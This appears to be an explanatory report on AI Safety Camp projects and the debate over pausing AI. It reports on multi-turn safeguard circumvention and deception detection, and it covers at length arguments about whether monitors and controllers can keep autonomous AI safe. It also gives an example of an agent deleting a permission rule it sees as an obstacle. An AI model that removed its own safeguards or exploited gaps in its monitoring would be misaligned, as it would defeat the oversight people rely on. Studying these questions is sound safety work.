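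The team compared its versions of quantilization with KL-regularised training, both in classical reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many steps before the outcome is known, and in training a language model that gives a single response and receives a single reward. Quantilization did better in both settings. AI Safety Camp gives no figures and lists only a short talk as output, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The team had trouble finding tasks with a suitable reference policy and ended up with one task in each setting. The result is encouraging for an idea that people have discussed far more than tested, but two tasks are too few to show how widely it holds.

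### Understanding Trust

Abram Demski's project looked for properties that tile, meaning they survive when an agent rewrites itself. For example, an agent might have a rule that it asks for permission before spending money. If it expects a version of itself without the rule to achieve more of what it wants, it has a reason to delete the rule. The rule tiles only if each version of the agent, judging by its own standards, prefers a successor that also asks.

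Demski treats this as a question of trust. An agent that trusts its future self to reason and act well has no need to tamper with it, so finding tiling properties mainly means finding the conditions for self-trust. AI Safety Camp listed three possible uses for such results: identifying when AI systems would want to preserve their own safety properties, identifying when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and testing theories of rational choice, since a theory is flawed if it implies that an agent should abandon it.

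During the camp, Demski lectured on this research agenda and met individually with each of the four other members most weeks. All four helped revise his paper on the approach, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors. The team recorded the lectures and planned to put them on YouTube for others who want to learn the subject. Hsia and Roman Malov continued to meet regularly with Demski after the camp. The team reported no new tiling theorem in its summary. The project's contribution was a clearer account of the agenda and a few more people able to work on it.

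### The other research projects

Diogo Cruz's team found that attempts to get round a model's safeguards work better when spread over a conversation. Raval's team found that examining a model's internal activity can reveal deception about as well as having another model judge its answers. The table groups the remaining projects by main output.

| Main output | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Reasoning in language models | GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation in several layers, DeepSeek in one and Gemma in none |
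| Paper | Representation engineering | A survey of the methods, their risks and open problems |
| Posts | Simulator theory | A series on how the risks differ if models are simulators or agents |
| Posts | Understanding features | A summary of one member's work on how models combine concepts |
| Posts | Wise AI advisers | A case for research on AI wisdom, with proposed next steps |
| Tool | AI Safety Scientist | A template for experiments on steering models, now part of the official code of Sakana's AI Scientist |
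| Tool | AI rights | A program that helps to track new literature |
| Tool | Autostructures | Prototype interfaces, including one that draws out the structure of conversations |
| Tool | Agentic superego | A prototype overseer that checks an AI agent's plans against general and personal rules |
| Unfinished | Differential equations | An interim report, with signs that a network estimates derivatives numerically |
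| Unfinished | Neuroscience | Small correlations between brain signals and activity in GPT-2 |
| Unfinished | Virtuous AI | More than 1,000 moral dilemmas, with human ratings under way |
| Unfinished | Universal values | Two early simulations of an assistant that serves people with competing needs |
| Unfinished | Algorithms of intelligence; factored space models | A website for the first and theoretical notes for the second |

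Team size does not explain which projects finished. The differential equations project had 23 members, several times the usual number, but reported only preliminary results. Five people in Imran's team carried out the Bayesian study with two academic supervisors.

The unfinished projects also differ in how much they claim. The neuroscience team said that its correlations needed more experiments, and the universal values team said the same of its first simulation. In that simulation, two characters with identical values competed for an assistant's help, which was given at random, and one flourished while the other collapsed. Masaharu Mizumoto's team, which works on virtuous AI, claimed more. It found that language models judge reward hacking more harshly when asked how virtuous it is than when asked whether it is morally correct, and concluded that virtue should be the better basis for training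 safe systems. But the team had not yet trained a model on that basis, and harsher judgements do not show that doing so would make a model behave better.

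## The projects to pause or stop AI and the dispute over them

The ninth edition, in early 2024, was the first to reserve an area for work on slowing or stopping AI development. It opened with 29 projects, four of them in this area. The organisers hoped to host 15 such projects the next year if they could raise the money, but they could not. AI Safety Camp announced 32 projects for AISC10, including five in this area.

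AI Safety Camp reported ten projects to pause or stop AI for the eleventh edition, but the list it posted seems to contain only eight. Subtracting Kralisch's 19 research projects from the total of 27 also leaves eight. The other two may have fallen through before applications opened. Even with eight, their share of all projects rose from 16% to 30%, partly because there were fewer research projects.

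The category also became broader. Its eight projects included organising local communities for the protest group Stop AI and modelling the routes to a treaty that would pause AI development, but also a study of psychological harm from chatbots and a scheme to help consumers put pressure on AI companies. Ellen wrote in *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI* that he takes well-defined projects that would robustly help to pause or stop AI and that respect other communities' concerns about it. At the ninth edition, the organisers rejected a third of the proposals in this area and a fifth of the others. For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp planned to develop more projects in neglected areas, "particularly for slowing down AI development".

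### What the four teams did

AI Safety Camp's published outputs include four of the five AISC10 projects. Chris Gerrby's team of five worked for PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI. Gerrby planned to write the movement's official growth strategy. The team would study tactics that had made other movements grow quickly, compare them with what PauseAI already did, and recommend ways to gain volunteers, donors and protesters within 6 to 12 months. In its summary, the team says it explored several ways to expand the movement but does not say which looked best.

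Marcel Mir's team of eight developed a modular course on the gaps that AI exposes in existing law. The plan covered copyright, privacy and liability, but the finished summary concentrates on liability in high-stakes sectors. It discusses who the parties are and how the law could divide responsibility among them when an AI system causes harm. The team's premise was that companies will deploy AI less recklessly if they know they will have to pay for the damage. Even if so, liability would not by itself pause AI development.

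The project to write a white paper on pausing training runs larger than GPT-4's had no lead in October, but Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, later headed its team of seven. The team studied the supply chain behind AI training. Training runs of that size need large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. A government that controlled one of these choke points could limit who trains large models without inspecting every data centre. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would become less effective over time, though, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation.

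The other project without a lead, a video campaign for Stop AI, went ahead with two people, Finn van der Velde and Sam Kirchner. The plan was to reach a million people a week with videos of up to a minute in which experts, teachers, nurses and construction workers explained why AI had to be stopped. Each video would link to a regular call, where people could sign up for a protest, donate, record their own video or invite three others to the next call. In the end the pair made short videos and posts about AI companies, gave presentations, and handed out leaflets in San Francisco several days a week for three months. They say they talked to thousands of people.

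None of the summaries reports a measured effect. Thousands of conversations are a lot of work for two people, but the number does not show how many listeners changed their minds or joined anything. The team could have tested this with little effort by using different leaflets on different days and comparing the sign-ups. Ananthi Al Ramiah, a member of Meindertsma's team, planned similar survey experiments at the eleventh edition to find out which messages increase public demand for responsible use of AI, and which make a campaign look fake or less credible.

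There is better evidence that the projects keep people involved. Al Ramiah and Manuela García Toro, who had been on Gerrby's team, both later led projects at the eleventh edition. Erik Leklem, who joined Al Ramiah's team there, wrote that the camp had been a big part of his decision to leave a career in the US government for AI safety. AI Safety Camp also reports that its alumni have held two jobs at PauseAI and that one was a founder of Stop AI. Some of these people would probably have become campaigners without the camp, and the same caveat applies to its other career figures.

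### The uncontrollability argument

People can support a pause without believing that control is impossible. Linsefors wants AI development to slow down because researchers do not seem to be on track to solve alignment in time. Ellen goes further. He argues that fully autonomous AI, meaning machinery that keeps learning and maintains itself without people, could never be controlled well enough to stay safe, however much time researchers had. The argument comes from Forrest Landry, an independent thinker with a metaphysical system of his own, and has five steps:

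1. A more capable system needs more components to process information.
2. The possible interactions among those components, and between them and the world, grow faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, but 100 form 4,950.
3. A control system has to detect the effects of these interactions, predict where they lead, and correct the harmful ones. It is simpler than the whole system, so it can cover only some of the possible effects, and it falls further behind as the system grows.
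4. Some of the effects that escape control help the components that cause them to survive or multiply. These effects accumulate, as in evolution.
5. Machines need different conditions from living things, so the changes eventually make the world unliveable for people.

Ellen's AISC10 project dealt only with the first three steps. Its proposal, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, left evolution and extinction to later work and conceded that nobody had yet turned the argument into a theorem. Landry had written the argument out in a mixture of computer programs and his own analytical language, which other researchers could not check. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had written with Landry before, needed eight hours of conversation to understand it.

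The proposal asked applicants not to look for flaws until they understood the model. Ellen and Landry were tired of critics who attacked a version of the argument they did not hold. The request is understandable, but it favours recruits who already find the argument plausible, and an unproved theorem should be tested by people trying to refute it.

The name "hashiness" comes from hash functions, which scramble data so that a tiny change in the input produces a completely different output. Sandberg suggested representing both the AI and its control system as functions on strings of 0s and 1s. Each function has a circuit complexity, which is how many simple logical operations it takes to compute, and a hashiness, which is how much it mixes information. The mathematical question is when a yes-or-no test exists that lets the control system keep the AI's output as desired.

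Suppose an AI's behaviour depends on 20 switches, each equally likely to be on or off. If the AI does harm whenever the first switch is on, a controller needs to monitor only that switch. If it does harm whenever an odd number of switches are on, a controller that monitors 19 of them can predict harm no better than chance, because the last switch decides the outcome. The second rule is still easy to compute, so a system can mix information thoroughly without being very complex. In a large system as scrambled as a hash function, even monitoring every switch might not help, because there may be no quicker way to predict the outcome than to run the system.

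Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu joined Ellen, Landry and Sandberg on the project, whose goal was to draft at least one paper by April. The team described its work as a "first, exploratory step" towards finding out which parameters matter, and whether the resources needed for control grow steadily, grow exponentially or jump at some threshold. These questions are central because the argument relies on the assumption that control falls further and further behind. The team left them open and did not report a proof.

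The announcement of a follow-up meeting in June 2025, *Limits to Control Workshop*, still listed the paper by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron as forthcoming. Sandberg was due to ask in his talk there whether any of the theoretical limits to control "actually tell us anything". The description of Stop AI's project at the eleventh edition was much less cautious, saying that in theory "perpetual control is as impossible as perpetual motion". The AISC10 team had established nothing about control comparable to the laws of thermodynamics, which rule out perpetual motion.

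### Does a controller have to track everything?

The third step is the weakest. A controller cannot foresee everything a complex system might do, but it may only need to keep the dangerous effects within bounds. A laptop's memory can be in more states than anyone could list, yet the laptop normally stops one program from overwriting another's data. The processor checks each attempt to use memory against a record of what the program may access, without having to predict what the program will do. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that writers on loss of control rarely say what control is, and define it as the "setting and getting of goals". By that definition, a controller can ignore any effect that has no bearing on the goal.

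An older impossibility result has the same gap. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that the limits of computing make it impossible in principle to contain a superintelligence. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. A program could run another program and do harm only if that one stops. A detector that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such detector can exist. But this rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A cautious detector could reject any program it cannot verify as harmless, which would block many harmless programs but let no harmful ones through.

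One critic who had read Ellen's research plans expected the team to prove something of this kind, but only under assumptions too strong for the result to apply much to real AI. The critic also pointed to semiconductor factories, where faults are constant but people and machines correct them before they build up into a disaster. Ellen replied that error correction is only part of what keeps factories safe. Factories also depend on living workers, so one that harmed too many of them could not keep running. Fully autonomous AI would no longer depend on people, leaving only the control system to keep it safe. This is a good reason to be cautious about giving up that dependence, but it does not show that the control system would fail.

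The laptop example also offers some support for Ellen's side. Its memory protection works because engineers can specify exactly what to forbid and every memory access goes through the same check. Harm to people is much harder to define and can happen in countless ways. Even the laptop's check is imperfect. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory so many times that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which it has no permission to change. The designers had checked for forbidden access but overlooked this physical side effect.

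Much therefore depends on how closely the dangerous outcomes are mixed with the safe ones. If AI began to damage the atmosphere, for instance, a controller could notice falling oxygen levels and respond without knowing which of a billion interactions had caused the fall. If tiny, undetectable differences separated safe outcomes from lethal ones, monitoring would not be enough. The hashiness model can represent either case, but neither the model nor a theorem about it would show which one real AI resembles.

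Lucius Bushnaq, the camp alumnus who later worked at Apollo Research, had argued about this with Ellen and Landry during the sixth edition. According to Ellen, Bushnaq thought a superintelligent AI would be powerful enough to control any of its effects that evolution could select for. Ellen answered that more intelligence requires more components, and that the number of effects to control grows even faster. Bushnaq was not convinced and eventually gave up because neither could get through to the other. Ellen complained that Bushnaq had dismissed the argument without saying which part was wrong. That is a fair complaint about the public exchange, but Ellen's answer depends on the same disputed step, because we can't infer how many effects an AI would have to control from how many are possible.

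A superintelligent AI might also protect its controls from gradual change. If it stores each bit three times and uses the majority value, an error rate of one in a thousand falls to about three in a million, provided the errors are independent. Ellen says in *The Control Problem* that researchers from mathematics and physics often underestimate what error correction involves in practice. Error correction also has a more basic limit, since it restores a known original and cannot determine whether a new behaviour is safe.

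A commenter on *Limits to Control Workshop* asked about AI that wants people to control it. The reply was that the planned talks were more about the AI's environment than its motives, and that it would feel unsafe to rely on an AI's cooperation without very strong reasons to trust it. Others accept that control may not work on arbitrarily powerful systems, but hope to keep AI safe long enough to get important work out of it, including work that helps with the next stage of the problem. The uncontrollability argument is about the long run, so it does not rule out this more modest aim.

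### Why donors disagreed

Some potential donors objected to the advocacy itself. Austin Chen of Manifund disliked the polarisation that comes with telling people to stop or pause AI, and might even have preferred artificial general intelligence to arrive sooner if forced to choose a side. A former participant valued technical safety research but thought that Ellen's campaigns against AI art and AI development probably made the camp harmful overall.

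Ellen pointed out that the camp hosted about five times as many other projects. He asked Chen whether the polarisation came from the idea of a pause or from the way people campaigned for it. He thought alignment researchers had every reason to support a slowdown, because it would give them more time, and that the conflict arose when they helped AI companies, for example by developing shallow techniques that made products easier to sell.

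Ellen had a related worry about the camp's technical work. Some projects assume that large AI systems are fairly easy to make safe. If alumni go on to promote or sell such solutions, companies can use them to make dangerous systems look safe, which Ellen calls safety-washing. He offered this as a possible reason not to donate, since some alumni had gone to OpenAI and DeepMind. But the worry applies much more to overselling a method than to studying it, and Ellen was enthusiastic about technical projects that thoroughly assess the safety problems companies have to fix.

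Linsefors agreed that much of the AI safety community was too friendly with the leading companies. She supported all the Stop/Pause AI projects and had suggested putting them first on the website to draw attention to them. Unlike Ellen, she thought technical alignment was worth attempting at the same time. Her position is easier to defend while the uncontrollability argument remains unproved, because a slowdown is more useful if researchers can make progress during it.

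Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected to Ellen's role. He thought stopping AI was a reasonable aim, and said that without Ellen's involvement he would have considered filling the funding gap himself. But he found Ellen's arguments incomprehensible and overconfident, and said that people had spent many hours explaining what was wrong with them and that Ellen had responded badly. He also thought it mattered who was in a position to influence a community's culture. He tentatively guessed that it would be slightly better if the camp closed and someone else started something similar.

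Ellen asked for specific examples and objected that people were judging him before discussing their differences. He said it would be interesting to see how Habryka reacted once a core part of the argument was put into mathematical form. The AISC10 team had only just begun that work.

Bushnaq shared Habryka's opinion of the argument but still backed the camp. He liked and respected Ellen, saw no sign that Ellen's reasoning had got worse since the sixth edition, and asked why that reasoning should outweigh the camp's strong track record. Habryka answered that the camp had changed too much for its earlier record to be a good guide. He has a point, because Arb Research studied the fourth to sixth editions, before project leads chose their own teams. But that leaves the quality of the later editions unknown, and Habryka's case for a decline rested largely on what people had told him.

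He also knew of three or four conversations in which people had hesitated to join because of Ellen. Linsefors doubted that this kept many away, and said Ellen's involvement in projects outside his own category was purely logistical. The sharp rise in applications that year makes a general boycott unlikely, though experienced researchers could still have stayed away.

Replacing Ellen would also have been difficult. Linsefors thought the camp needed at least one organiser with a long-term commitment. Ellen had filled that role from the start, and he also did most of the fundraising. She estimated that without such a person, the camp would have about a 50% chance each year of shutting down for lack of people to run it. She ruled herself out, and thought it was too early to say whether Kralisch could take over.
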